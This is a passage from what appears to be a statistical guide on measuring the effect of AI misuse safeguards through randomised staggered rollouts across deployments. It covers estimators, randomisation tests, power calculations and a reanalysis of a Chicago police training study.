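A company with a dozen deployments can avoid the drawbacks of switchbacks by giving each deployment one random start date and leaving the safeguard on afterwards. Suppose it has 12 deployments and launches a safeguard in four waves of three, at the start of months 4, 5, 6 and 7. A lottery decides which deployments go into which wave. There are

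$$\frac{12!}{3!\,3!\,3!\,3!}=369{,}600$$

possible assignments, all equally likely. The company could run this lottery by drawing names from a hat, three at a time.

In month 4, three of the twelve deployments have the safeguard, and every set of three had the same chance of going first. Six have it in month 5, nine in month 6, and all twelve from month 7 on.

In medical research, a stepped-wedge trial is one in which every unit eventually gets the treatment. *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes it as a staggered experiment with no never-treated group, but still defines effects by comparison with a hypothetical group that never starts. The design suits safeguards because no region stays unprotected permanently. But the comparison ends when the last wave starts. In this example, the first wave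 has had the safeguard for only three months by then, so the company can't estimate longer-term effects without further assumptions.

### The effect of starting in one wave instead of another

So far, each deployment has had two potential outcomes per period, one with the safeguard and one without. In a staggered rollout, misuse in month 6 may also depend on how long the safeguard has been on, so each deployment needs one potential outcome for every possible start date. Let $Y_{it}(g)$ be the misuse rate of deployment $i$ in month $t$ if it starts in month $g$, with $g=\infty$ if it never starts. The average effect in month $t$ of starting in month $g$ instead of month $g'$ is

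$$\tau_{t,gg'}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Y_{it}(g)-Y_{it}(g')\big).$$

The meaning of this quantity depends on the month. If $g=4$ and $g'=6$, then in month 5 it compares having the safeguard with still waiting for it. From month 6 on, it measures the effect of two extra months of exposure, since the safeguard is on either way. In month 3, it is zero unless people change their behaviour in anticipation, and the rest of this section assumes they don't.

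The obvious estimate is the average misuse rate in one wave minus the average in the other. Athey and Imbens prove that this is unbiased when the dates are random. To estimate the effect of starting in month $g$ rather than never, the analyst can compare that wave with all the waves that haven't started yet.

With three deployments in a wave, each of these estimates is noisy, so analysts usually average several. Suppose the safeguard is an enforced usage policy that takes effect gradually as bans accumulate. It prevents 1 case of misuse per 100,000 requests in its first month, 5 in its second, 12 in its third and 22 in its fourth. The table shows the effects the company can estimate before the comparison ends.

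| Start date | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Average for the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | −1 | −5 | −12 | −6 |
| Month 5 | | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Month 6 | | | −1 | −1 |
| Average for the month | −1 | −3 | −6 | |

Averaging by calendar month gives −1, −3 and −6, the policy's average effect each month in the deployments that had it. Averaging by time since the start gives −1, −5 and −12, which shows how the effect builds up in a typical deployment. A single overall figure depends on the weights. The plain average of the six effects is −4.2, but the average of the three monthly averages is −3.3. Before the draw, the company should choose which average to use.

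Averages by time since the start can mislead. The −12 comes from one wave in one month. If a new way of evading bans had spread in month 6 and weakened the policy everywhere, the analyst might wrongly conclude that the policy wears off in its third month. *Fit CATE Once* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) uses permutation tests to check for any effect a given time after the start, comparing units that started on one date with units still untreated at the later time.

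### Why a standard regression can give the wrong sign

Many analysts would instead put the whole panel into a two-way fixed effects regression:

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\tau W_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

The regression has a constant $\alpha_i$ for each deployment and $\lambda_t$ for each month. $W_{it}$ is 1 when the safeguard is on and 0 otherwise. With two groups and two periods, the estimate of $\tau$, the coefficient on $W_{it}$, is the same as the difference-in-differences estimate.

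For months 1 to 7 of the usage-policy example, the regression's estimate averages +0.54 over the lottery, a slight increase in misuse. Yet the policy reduces misuse in every month it is on, by 6.5 on average.

The trouble comes mostly from month 7, when the last wave has just started and the regression uses the earlier waves as controls even though they already have the policy. The policy lowers misuse in the last wave by 1. In the first wave it lowers misuse by a further 10, as its effect grows from −12 to −22. Subtracting the first wave's change from the last wave's gives −1 − (−10) = +9, as if the policy had increased misuse in the last wave.

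Athey and Imbens show what the regression estimates when the dates are random. It is unbiased for a weighted average of the effects of starting on each date compared with never starting. The weights sum to one, but some can be negative. The weight on deployment $i$ in month $t$ is proportional to

$$W_{it}-\bar W_{i\cdot}-\bar W_{\cdot t}+\bar W,$$

where the averages are over the deployment's months, over all deployments in that month, and over the whole panel. Early starters have a high $\bar W_{i\cdot}$ and late months have a high $\bar W_{\cdot t}$, so early starters in late months can get negative weights. In the example, the total weights on the first to fourth months of exposure are 0.84, 0.30, −0.02 and −0.12. The largest effect, −22, therefore enters with the wrong sign.

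Randomising the dates doesn't solve this, because the problem is how the regression weights the effects. The regression would be unbiased if the effect were constant over time and depended only on whether the safeguard was on. But bans accumulate and people learn to evade classifiers, so the effect is unlikely to stay constant. Leaving out month 7 removes the negative weights in this example. The regression then gives −2.0 on average, still less than half the size of −4.2, because it puts no weight on the third month of exposure. It is safer to estimate the effect for each wave and month separately and then average them with weights chosen in advance.

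### Adjusting for past misuse

Comparisons between waves are unbiased but may be very noisy. Roth and Sant'Anna (2022), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, reduce the noise by using misuse from before the rollout. In the simplest case, there is one period before the rollout and one after it, and only some deployments get the safeguard. Their estimator is

$$\hat\theta_\beta=\big(\bar Y_{2,\text{on}}-\bar Y_{2,\text{off}}\big)-\beta\big(\bar Y_{1,\text{on}}-\bar Y_{1,\text{off}}\big),$$

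the difference between the two groups after the rollout minus $\beta$ times the difference before it. Setting $\beta=0$ gives difference in means, and $\beta=1$ gives difference-in-differences.

When timing is random, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\beta$. The difference before the rollout arises only by chance and averages zero over the possible random assignments, so the choice of $\beta$, the multiple of that difference we subtract, affects how noisy the estimate is but not its average.

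For instance, the lottery picks one of deployments A to D from the first example to get the classifier in week 4. The pre-rollout figure is the average for weeks 1 to 3.

| Deployment drawn | Difference before rollout | Error, β = 0 | Error, β = 1 | Error, β = 1.37 | Error, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | +11 | +3 | 0.0 | −5 |
| B | −6.7 | −9 | −2.3 | +0.1 | +4.3 |
| C | +22.7 | +31 | +8.3 | −0.1 | −14.3 |
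| D | −24 | −33 | −9 | −0.1 | +15 |

The errors in every column sum to zero, apart from rounding, but with $\beta=1.37$ each error is close to zero. Misuse rose by about a third everywhere, so a deployment that used to be 10 above the others would now be about 14 above them, and difference-in-differences subtracts only 10 of that gap.

Often the best $\beta$ is below 1, because a high rate in one period is partly chance and won't fully persist. Suppose untreated misuse varies equally across deployments in both periods, with correlation $\rho$ between the periods, and the safeguard has the same effect everywhere. The variance of the estimator is then proportional to

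$$1+\beta^2-2\rho\beta.$$

The variance is $1$ for difference in means, $2(1-\rho)$ for difference-in-differences, and $1-\rho^2$ for the best choice, $\beta=\rho$. Difference-in-differences loses the most precision when misuse is erratic (low $\rho$). If $\rho=0.2$, the three values are 1, 1.6 and 0.96, so difference-in-differences is much noisier than difference in means, which ignores the past. If $\rho=0.9$, its variance is 0.20, barely above the minimum of 0.19.

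In a staggered rollout, the estimator becomes

$$\hat\theta_\beta=\hat\theta_0-\hat X'\beta.$$

Here $\hat\theta_0$ is the chosen average of differences between waves, and $\hat X$ contains one or more differences between waves from before either had started. Several popular versions of difference-in-differences for staggered data, including one by Callaway and Sant'Anna, are special cases with $\beta=1$. The least noisy choice is

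$$\beta^*=\operatorname{Var}(\hat X)^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat X,\hat\theta_0).$$

The analyst doesn't know these variances and covariances, so Roth and Sant'Anna estimate them from the variation within each wave. They prove that with many units, the effect estimate is almost as precise as it would be with the true values.

### Estimating β with few deployments

With few units, estimating $\beta$ introduces bias. The estimate of $\beta$ depends on which deployments the lottery picked, so the errors no longer have to cancel.

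Suppose five deployments had misuse rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per 100,000 before the rollout. Afterwards, the first four are unchanged, but a jailbreak raises the fifth to 10. The lottery gives two of the five a classifier that does nothing. Calculating the error for all ten possible pairs gives these results:

| Method | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 3.2 |
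| Difference-in-differences | 0 | 2.0 |
| β estimated from the data | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| Best fixed β (2.0) | 0 | 1.4 |

Estimating $\beta$ still gives a smaller typical error than difference-in-differences here, but a useless classifier now appears, on average, to prevent some misuse. About 60% of the possible gain over difference-in-differences is also lost.

In Roth and Sant'Anna's simulations with 25 units in each group, the estimator's standard deviation was at most 2% higher than that of difference in means or difference-in-differences, and in some settings it was far lower. The risk of unreliable confidence intervals grows with the number of past differences in $\hat X$, so they recommend keeping that number small compared with the square root of the number of units. In one simulation with 5,537 units and 1,975 past differences, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time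 did so at most 4% of the time. The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so a company with 12 deployments should probably use only one past difference.

Another problem is that a wave of three deployments gives a very poor estimate of the variation within the wave, and a wave of one gives none. A company can avoid this by choosing $\beta$ from older logs before the draw, for example by checking how well each month's misuse rates predicted those a few months later. Since $\beta$ is then fixed, the estimator is exactly unbiased, and a poor choice of $\beta$ only makes it noisier.

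### The Chicago police training rollout

Roth and Sant'Anna applied their estimator to a randomised rollout of police training in Chicago. The course taught officers to show respect, neutrality and transparency when using their authority. The police department assigned training dates at random, and the researchers looked at three monthly outcomes for each officer: complaints, complaints that investigators upheld, and uses of force. Their data cover 5,537 officers over 72 months. There were 47 start dates between month 17 and month 72, with 3 to 575 officers starting on each.

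The original study, published in 2020, found that the training greatly reduced all three outcomes. Roth and Sant'Anna then discovered that the analysis had not adjusted for the different sizes of the groups trained in different months, and they worked with the original researchers on a correction. In *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"*, Wood, Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that the problem had inflated the estimates. Using Callaway and Sant'Anna's version of difference-in-differences, the team no longer found a significant effect on complaints. The effect on force was borderline, and all the intervals were wide.

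Roth and Sant'Anna's newer estimator gave much narrower intervals. The table shows the average effects as percentages of each outcome's mean before the training, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Mean per officer per month | Difference-in-differences | Roth and Sant'Anna | Ratio of interval widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 0.052 | −16% (−33% to +1%) | −5% (−13% to +4%) | 2.0 |
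| Upheld complaints | 0.004 | +2% (−75% to +79%) | −15% (−33% to +2%) | 4.3 |
| Uses of force | 0.051 | −25% (−46% to −4%) | −18% (−32% to −3%) | 1.5 |

The new interval for complaints rules out reductions of more than 13%, compared with 33% for the old one. Standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller across the three outcomes and three ways of averaging the effects. The largest gain in precision was for upheld complaints averaged by calendar month, where the old interval ran from −194% to +90%.

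In simulations based on the complaints data, the new estimator reduced the standard deviation by a factor of up to 1.85 with the same number of officers. The older method would need roughly 3.4 times as many officers to match the largest reduction.

A company should expect smaller gains. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method subtracts the full difference in the month before training, and one month of complaints predicts an officer's future record poorly. When Roth and Sant'Anna combined the months into years in their simulations, the standard deviation for complaints was only 20% to 30% higher with the older method than with the newer one. A misuse rate based on millions of requests may also be fairly stable, though rare categories of misuse could behave more like upheld complaints.

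The rollout also didn't follow the lottery perfectly. Some officers may have volunteered to train before their assigned dates, especially near the end, and the data include only the actual training dates. When Roth and Sant'Anna left out everyone trained in the final year, the estimated effect on force shrank and was no longer significant. A company should therefore record both the date it drew for each deployment and the date the safeguard went live. If the two differ, the analyst can still compare deployments by their drawn dates, which remain random, to estimate the effect of being scheduled for an earlier start.

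### Deployments of very different sizes

The mistake in the first Chicago analysis is easy to repeat with AI deployments, since one region may have a hundred times the traffic of another. Using misuse rates instead of counts avoids the simplest form of the error, but the company still has to decide how much weight to give each deployment. Chen and Li study this question for experiments that randomise whole groups of people (clusters). They define effects that weight every person equally and effects that weight every cluster equally. A company can similarly choose to weight every request equally or every deployment equally.

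To estimate the effect per request, the analyst can multiply each deployment's misuse rate by its share of all requests and by the number of deployments. The plain average of these scaled rates is the company-wide misuse rate, so the analyst can compare waves as before. Chen and Li find that estimators that use such scaled totals and adjust for background variables are more efficient than similar ones based on cluster averages or individual data.

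Their theory assumes many clusters, none of which dominates. Suppose one of the 12 deployments has 40% of the requests. Its rate is multiplied by 12 × 0.4 = 4.8, while the other 11 have an average multiplier of about 0.65, so the result depends heavily on which wave includes the large deployment. Counting deployments equally would give a steadier estimate, but it would measure something that may matter less to the company. Splitting the large deployment into several countries before drawing the start dates would help, as long as the company can switch the safeguard on separately in each.

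### MUSC with several treated deployments

Bottmer and colleagues extend MUSC to several treated units by giving the weight matrix one row for each set of units that the lottery could have picked. In month 4, there are

$$\binom{12}{3}=220$$

possible sets of three. In each row, the three treated deployments have a weight of 1/3 each, and the other nine have weights of zero or less that sum to −1. Every column must again sum to zero across the rows. The analyst chooses the weights and an intercept for each row by fitting all 220 rows together to past misuse. With equal chances for every set, the result is an unbiased estimate of the average effect in the three deployments that actually got the safeguard.

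Each deployment is treated in 55 of the 220 sets, which adds 55/3, or about 18.3, to its column. Its donor weights over the other 165 sets must therefore also total about 18.3, an average of 1/9 per set, as in a plain difference in means. But MUSC can give a deployment more weight in sets where it resembles the three treated deployments and less where it doesn't.

The analyst needs a different matrix each month. In month 5, six deployments have the safeguard, and there are 924 possible sets of six. In month 6, nine have it, so only three donors remain and there is little room to adjust the weights. MUSC is therefore likely to help most early in the rollout.

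These estimates are averages by calendar month. In month 5, for example, three deployments are in their first month with the safeguard and three are in their second. An analyst who wants only the second-month effect could build a matrix that compares the first wave with the six deployments still without the safeguard and gives the second wave no weight. The matrix would need a row for each of 18,480 possible arrangements, which a computer can still handle.

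### Choosing between MUSC and the Roth–Sant'Anna estimator

Bottmer and colleagues consider synthetic control methods most valuable in experiments with relatively few units, several past periods, and outcomes strongly correlated over time and between units. A company with 12 regions and a year of weekly data meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if misuse rises and falls together in groups of regions, for example because jailbreaks spread within a language. MUSC can then match Spanish-speaking regions with each other. The Roth–Sant'Anna estimator adjusts for past differences between whole waves instead of searching for the best match.

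The Roth–Sant'Anna estimator is the better choice when each wave has dozens of units, as it might if a company gave its business customers random start dates. It needs as little as one past period and directly estimates effects by time since the start. MUSC becomes impractical at that scale because there are too many possible sets of first-wave customers, more than $10^{47}$ if 50 of 200 customers are in the first wave.

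Neither paper tests the two estimators against each other. For 12 deployments in waves of three, MUSC seems the safer choice if the company has data from many past periods to fit it to. With only a few past periods, the Roth–Sant'Anna estimator with $\beta$ fixed before the draw is simpler and still exactly unbiased, but estimating $\beta$ from waves of three would be hard to justify.

Roth and Sant'Anna point out that difference-in-differences may still be valid if managers ignore the lottery and choose the dates themselves, provided that misuse in early and late starters would have followed parallel trends without the safeguard.

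## Standard errors, randomisation tests and statistical power

Even an unbiased estimator such as MUSC can be far off in a company's single draw, so the company needs to know how large the error might be. If it chose the deployment by lottery, it can work this out at least partly from the lottery.

### The exact variance

When each of $N$ deployments has the same chance of getting the safeguard, there are only $N$ possible errors. The variance of an unbiased estimator is the average of their squares:

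$$V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(M_{i0}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{ij}Y_{jt}(0)\Big)^2.$$

For a biased estimator, the same formula gives the mean squared error. The formula is exact for any number of deployments and requires no assumptions about how misuse evolves. In the first example, difference in means had errors of +11, −9, +31 and −33 for deployments A to D. The variance is therefore 563, and its square root, 23.7, is the true standard error.

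A company can't calculate this variance directly, because it never sees the treated deployment's rate without the safeguard. Bottmer and colleagues show how to estimate it without bias from the untreated deployments. For each untreated deployment, the analyst multiplies the gaps between it and the other untreated deployments by its row of weights, adds the results, and squares the total. This leaves out every gap that involves the treated deployment, so the formula scales up the remaining terms to compensate.

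The scaling of each term depends on how many of the lottery's possible draws allow it to be observed. Squaring a sum of gaps gives products that involve either two or three deployments. Two given deployments both stay untreated in $N-2$ of the $N$ draws, and three given deployments in $N-3$ of them. The formula divides by these numbers where the true variance divides by $N$, and treats the intercepts similarly. With only three deployments, no draw leaves all three untreated, so the method needs at least four.

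For difference in means in the four-deployment example, the formula gives these results:

| Deployment drawn | Error of the estimate | Estimated variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +11 | 784 | 28.0 |
| B | −9 | 804 | 28.4 |
| C | +31 | 364 | 19.1 |
| D | −33 | 300 | 17.3 |

The four estimated variances average 563, exactly the true value. But an analyst who drew D would report the smallest standard error for the estimate with the largest error. This is because C and D have the most extreme misuse rates, so the remaining three look more alike once the lottery removes either of them. The past data would give some warning, since D's misuse was also far below the others' before the rollout.

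The variance estimator is unbiased only because the target is the effect on the treated deployment. The error in that estimate depends only on rates without the safeguard, which the company observes in every other deployment. If the target were the average effect over all deployments, the error would also depend on how rates with and without the safeguard vary together, and nobody can observe both in the same deployment and week. Ordinary randomised experiments have the same problem, so analysts usually report a variance that is too large on average. If the safeguard has the same effect everywhere, the formula above also applies to the average effect.

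Bottmer and colleagues extend the estimator to several treated deployments, but their formula needs at least two more untreated deployments than treated ones. In the rollout with 12 deployments in waves of three, the formula works in month 4, when three deployments have the safeguard and nine don't, but fails in month 5, when six have it and six don't.

### The placebo variance

A more common method is to set the treated deployment aside and pretend that each of the others in turn received the safeguard. The analyst refits the weights each time and averages the squares of the resulting estimates. None of these deployments has the safeguard, so any nonzero estimate is an error.

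Removing a deployment is a problem because it changes the matches available to the others. Bottmer and colleagues give an example with four units in two pairs of perfect twins, where each unit's twin is its synthetic control and the true variance is zero. When the lottery treats one unit, the placebo method excludes it and its twin gets a worse match, which makes the placebo variance too large.

The placebo variance can also be too small. In another of their examples, the twins match in the past but always differ by 1 in the treated period, so the true variance is 1. With one unit removed, the balanced weights spread over both remaining donors and some of the noise averages out. If the two pairs had the same average level in the past, the placebo variance is 0.5.

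The difference was tiny in real data. Bottmer and colleagues used log wages in 20 US states and averaged the results over every state that the lottery could have drawn:

| Estimator | True standard error | Unbiased formula | Placebo method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.1157 | 0.1157 | 0.1158 |
| Standard synthetic control | 0.0518 | 0.0518 | 0.0521 |
| MUSC | 0.0490 | 0.0490 | 0.0489 |
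| Difference-in-differences | 0.0553 | 0.0553 | 0.0554 |

With 20 fairly similar deployments, either method would probably work. But the averages don't show how much the standard error varies from draw to draw, which was the problem with C and D.

A standard error also isn't enough to construct a confidence interval. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, relies on errors following a bell curve, which happens when an estimate averages over many treated units. With one treated deployment, the error is a single draw from a small set of possible values, whose distribution could have any shape. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, warn that standard methods may be unreliable in this situation even when the total sample is large.

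### A randomisation test, step by step

A randomisation test avoids both the standard error and the bell curve. It has four steps:

1. Assume that the safeguard had no effect in any deployment in any week. Every recorded misuse rate is then also the rate without the safeguard, so no outcomes are missing.
2. List every assignment that the lottery could have produced.
3. For each one, pretend that it was the real assignment and recompute the estimate, including the weights.
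4. Find the share of assignments, counting the real one, whose estimate is at least as extreme as the real estimate. This share is the p-value.

If the safeguard does nothing, the real assignment is equally likely to have any rank in the list, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the company randomly picks one of ten deployments to receive the safeguard and estimates that misuse fell by 14 per 100,000. It then repeats the estimate for each of the other nine, as if that one had been treated. If those nine placebo estimates all lie between −9 and +11, the real one is the most extreme and the p-value is 1/10. With ten deployments the p-value can't be any lower, even if misuse in the treated deployment drops to zero. The company could have known before it started that the result would not meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

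The smallest possible p-value depends on the lottery:

| Lottery | Possible assignments | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10 deployments | 10 | 0.10 |
| One of 10 deployments and one of 20 weeks | 200 | 0.005 |
| Four fixed dates dealt to four deployments | 24 | 0.042 |
| Four deployments, each drawing its own date from 8 weeks | 4,096 | 0.0002 |
| 12 deployments in four waves of three | 369,600 | 0.000003 |

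For the last lottery, the analyst can use a random sample of a few thousand assignments instead of all of them, and add the actual assignment to the sample.

These totals can include only dates that were chosen at random. Halkiewicz and Kałuża (2025), in *Finite-Sample Inference for the Difference-in-Differences Estimator via Dual-Margin Permutation*, propose shuffling the time labels as well as the treatment labels, which greatly increases the number of comparisons. They acknowledge that calendar time isn't random in most such studies, so the shuffling needs an extra assumption. A company that chose week 9 because its engineers were free has only ten possible assignments, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.10.

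The analyst can use any estimator in step 3, including one based on a machine-learning model of misuse. Zheng and Zhang point out that a better model can make the test more powerful, but that analysts who fit the model to the actual start dates must also refit it for every pretend assignment. Otherwise the ranking is biased toward the real assignment.

### Serial correlation

Misuse in one week usually resembles misuse the week before, but ordinary regression standard errors are calculated as if the weeks were independent, so they are too small. Halkiewicz and Kałuża cite work from 2004 that found rejection rates several times the intended level, even in large samples.

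The randomisation test stays valid whatever the pattern over time, because it treats the misuse rates as fixed and only the assignment as random. But serial correlation can still make a real effect hard to detect, partly because extra weeks add little new information. If the correlation between one week and the next is 0.9 and fades steadily over longer gaps, an average over 12 weeks is about as noisy as an average over 1.5 independent weeks.

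The other reason is that nearby start dates give similar estimates. If misuse falls in week 9 and stays low, a pretend start in week 8 or week 10 also shows a large fall. Those assignments rank close to the real one, or above it if noise makes their estimates larger, so the p-value rarely reaches its minimum.

Chen (2026), in *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset*, works out the power of randomisation tests when the start date is drawn separately for each deployment. If misuse without the safeguard fluctuates around a constant level, the p-value for a given effect shrinks roughly in proportion to $K^{-N}$, where $K$ is the number of possible start weeks and $N$ the number of deployments. Lengthening the record without widening the window of start dates adds little power. The result doesn't hold if misuse has a trend or a sudden shift that looks like the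 start of a safeguard, because the test can't distinguish that change from an effect.

### What a small p-value means

Rejecting the null hypothesis of no effect anywhere shows only that the safeguard had some effect, which, as Chen notes, may be small, brief or confined to a few deployments. Alvarez and Ferman (2025), in *On the relationship between prediction intervals, tests of sharp nulls and inference*, show that a test of this hypothesis is also a valid test of the average effect on the treated units if the effect is the same in all of them. That assumption is strong for a classifier, because it may work better in English than in Thai.

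Under the same assumption, the analyst can use the test to construct a confidence interval. To test whether the safeguard prevented exactly 5 cases per 100,000, the analyst adds 5 back to the treated deployment's rates and runs the test again. The interval contains every value that the test doesn't reject. With one treated deployment out of ten, the test can't reject any value at the 5% level, so the 95% interval contains every possible effect. A 90% interval may still be informative.

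Chen's own tests address more specific questions, such as whether the effect exceeded a given size in at least a given number of deployment-weeks. They assume that a safeguard's effect doesn't depend on how long it has been on. A policy under which bans accumulate would violate this assumption. If duration can change the effect by any amount, the worst-case p-value for a test based on average differences is 1, whatever the data. The analyst can make the test usable by assuming a limit on how much duration matters, but then has to defend that limit.

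### Finer placebo tests

With one treated unit among a few dozen, the p-value from the standard placebo test can change only in coarse steps of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. Lei and Sudijono (2025), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, replace the test's single ranking with many three-way comparisons, each between the treated unit and two untreated ones. In each comparison, the analyst builds a synthetic control for each of the three from the remaining units and finds which of the three departs most from its synthetic control. The measure of departure is usually the misfit after the start date divided by the misfit before it, so a unit that never fitted well doesn't automatically score highest. The p-value is the share of comparisons in which the treated unit doesn't have the largest departure.

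With ten deployments there are 36 matches, so the p-value moves in steps of 1/36 instead of 1/10. The finer scale comes with a weaker guarantee on false positives. For a fixed set of outcomes and a 5% threshold, Lei and Sudijono prove only that the test gives a false positive at most 10% of the time with ten units. They also prove that when the threshold is below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of units, any test that keeps its false positive rate at or below the threshold for every fixed set of outcomes has no power, unless it adds random noise to the p-value. Adding noise is unattractive because an analyst could quietly redraw it until the result looked good.

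They hope the false-positive rate is zero for many sets of outcomes, which would bring the average rate below the threshold. In their simulations with 30 US states and a 2% threshold, the rate was zero for most subsamples and averaged below 2%. The new test was better than a rough version of the placebo test at detecting large effects and slightly worse at detecting medium ones. For California's tobacco law, the new test gave a p-value of 0.024 and the standard test gave 0.026, the lowest it can give with 39 states.

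For a company with 15 or 20 deployments, the tournament provides reasonable supporting evidence. With five, each match leaves only two donors. The average guarantee also treats the misuse rates as random, so it does not rely on the lottery alone. Adding a second treated deployment seems a better way to lower the smallest possible p-value. Treating two of ten deployments gives 45 possible assignments and a smallest p-value of 0.022.

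### When some deployments were more likely to go first

The tests described so far give every assignment the same probability. If the company held a weighted lottery, the analyst can use the known weights, but if managers chose the rollout order using traits the analyst can observe, such as a region's size or past misuse, the weights have to be estimated.

Shaikh and Toulis (2021), in *Randomization Tests in Observational Studies with Staggered Adoption of Treatment*, do this with a Cox model, a standard tool for studying how long it takes until an event happens. From the traits and start dates of all units, the model estimates each unit's chance of being the first to adopt:

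$$\omega_i=\frac{\exp(X_i'\beta)}{\sum_k\exp(X_k'\beta)},$$

where $X_i$ contains the traits of unit $i$ when the first unit adopts, and $\beta$ measures how strongly each trait speeds up adoption. The analyst then computes the test statistic as if each unit in turn had been first. The p-value is the total chance $\omega_i$ of the units whose statistic is at least as large as the real one's.

In their simulations, when the trait affected both timing and outcomes, a test that wrongly assumed equal chances rejected a true hypothesis of no effect 14% to 21% of the time, compared with an intended rate of 5%. Their weighted test stayed close to 5%. But when adoption followed a pattern that the Cox model doesn't allow, its false-positive rate reached 18%, about as bad as assuming equal chances. Power was also low, since with 25 units the test detected real effects only 6% to 24% of the time, depending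 on the effect's size and the trait's influence.

The tobacco study shows how much the weights can matter. Shaikh and Toulis estimated that California had a 4.4% chance of being the first state to raise tobacco taxes sharply, compared with 10.4% for Nevada and 0.13% for Kentucky. California had the most extreme statistic of the 39 states, so its p-value was its chance of going first, 0.044, rather than the 0.026 (1/39) that equal weights would give. By the same logic, if a company has a 40% chance of launching first in its riskiest market, a launch there cannot give a p-value below 0.40.

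The method needs many units because the analyst must estimate $\beta$, and the units must adopt at different times because the model rules out ties. A company with 12 deployments in waves of three meets neither condition. The method also can't correct for reasons for adoption timing that nobody recorded. Lei and Sudijono instead ask how unequal the chances of treatment would have to be to overturn a result. In the tobacco study, their p-value could exceed 0.05 once some states' chances differed from equal chances by a factor of about 1.4.

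### How large an effect a rollout can detect

Before the lottery, a company should work out whether it could detect a plausible effect. Noise in the estimate comes mainly from the randomness of the counts and the imperfect match between a deployment and its synthetic control.

If cases of misuse occur independently, a count of $n$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt n$, or $1/\sqrt n$ as a share of the count. This counting noise is 10% with 100 confirmed cases and 50% with four. It depends on the number of cases the auditors confirm, so if a region has 2,000 harmful answers a week but the audit sample contains only 100 of them, the noise is still 10%.

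The matching error is often larger. A company can estimate it before the draw by running pretend rollouts on old logs. Suppose the error for one treated deployment has a standard deviation of 15% of the base rate, counting noise included. The usual formula for the smallest detectable effect, which *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) applies to an experiment on software downloads, is

$$(1.96+0.84)\times\text{standard error}.$$

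An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For estimates to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. With a standard error of 15%, the smallest detectable effect is therefore 42%. With four treated deployments and independent errors, the standard error halves to 7.5% and the smallest detectable effect falls to 21%.

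Both figures are optimistic. Errors are unlikely to be independent if the four deployments share donors or face the same jailbreak. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the smallest detectable effect is 33%, and each further deployment reduces it by less. The formula also assumes normally distributed errors and a known standard error. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that with few independent groups, analysts usually replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution. If the company estimates the 15% from nine untreated deployments, the 42% rises to about 48%. If it relies on a randomisation test with one treated deployment out of ten, it can't detect any effect at the 5% level.

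The company should express the result as a share of the base rate, because an effect that is small in standard deviations can be large relative to the average. The software experiment could detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations, but downloads vary so much between packages that it could rule out only effects above 73% of the average. Misuse may be similarly uneven if a few accounts send most of the harmful requests.

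Statistically significant results from an underpowered rollout also tend to overstate the effect. Suppose the standard error is 15% and the safeguard really cuts misuse by 20%. The company will detect this only about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the estimate will be at least 29%, nearly 1.5 times the true effect.

For common misuse such as spam or simple fraud, a rollout over a dozen deployments can therefore detect a large reduction but will probably miss a modest one. A bigger audit helps only up to a point. If the matching error alone is 15%, increasing the number of confirmed cases from 100 to 400 lowers the smallest detectable effect from about 50% to 44%. Treating more deployments or finding better donors would help more.

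A reduction in rare misuse is much harder to detect. Suppose a deployment would have four confirmed cases on average without the safeguard, and the company somehow knows this average exactly. If the safeguard had no effect, there would be no cases only 1.8% of the time, so seeing none would be significant. There would be one or none 9% of the time, so a single case would leave the result inconclusive. The safeguard must prevent about 94% of misuse for there to be an 80% chance of seeing no cases.

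Catastrophic misuse is too rare for a direct test. Seeing no cases is statistically significant only if the company would otherwise expect at least three, which would take 30 years for the once-in-ten-years attack considered earlier.

### Looking at the results during the rollout

A safety team will want to check the results every week, but an ordinary p-value is valid only if the team analyses the data once, at a time fixed in advance. If a safeguard has no effect and the team tests it at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of new data, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. A team that stops at the first significant result will also tend to overestimate the effect.

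Anytime-valid methods solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value. The team can then check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they must be valid at every possible stopping time.

Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, build such sequences for experiments in which people join over time and outcomes arrive late. Misuse data often arrive late because reviewers may need weeks to confirm a case. The target is the total effect so far, which is the difference between the outcomes that would have arrived by today if everyone had been treated and those that would have arrived if no one had. The analyst doesn't have to predict outcomes that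 haven't arrived.

The usual proof for confidence sequences requires the error to be a martingale, meaning that its next change averages zero given everything known so far. Lindon and Kallus prove that the error in the estimated effect is not a martingale, because a treatment can change when an outcome arrives as well as whether it does. The error for each group separately is a martingale if the assignments are revealed in the right order in the proof. Lindon and Kallus therefore build one sequence for each group and combine the two, splitting the 5% error rate between them.

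This suits a test that randomises millions of accounts but fits a rollout over 12 deployments poorly. The guarantee is approximate and needs many units, and the method assumes that each unit is randomised independently and doesn't affect the others. Lindon and Kallus also don't recommend using the intervals to stop early and declare a winner when conditions are changing. A classifier that is clearly ahead in week 3 may lose its lead by week 10 if a bypass spreads.

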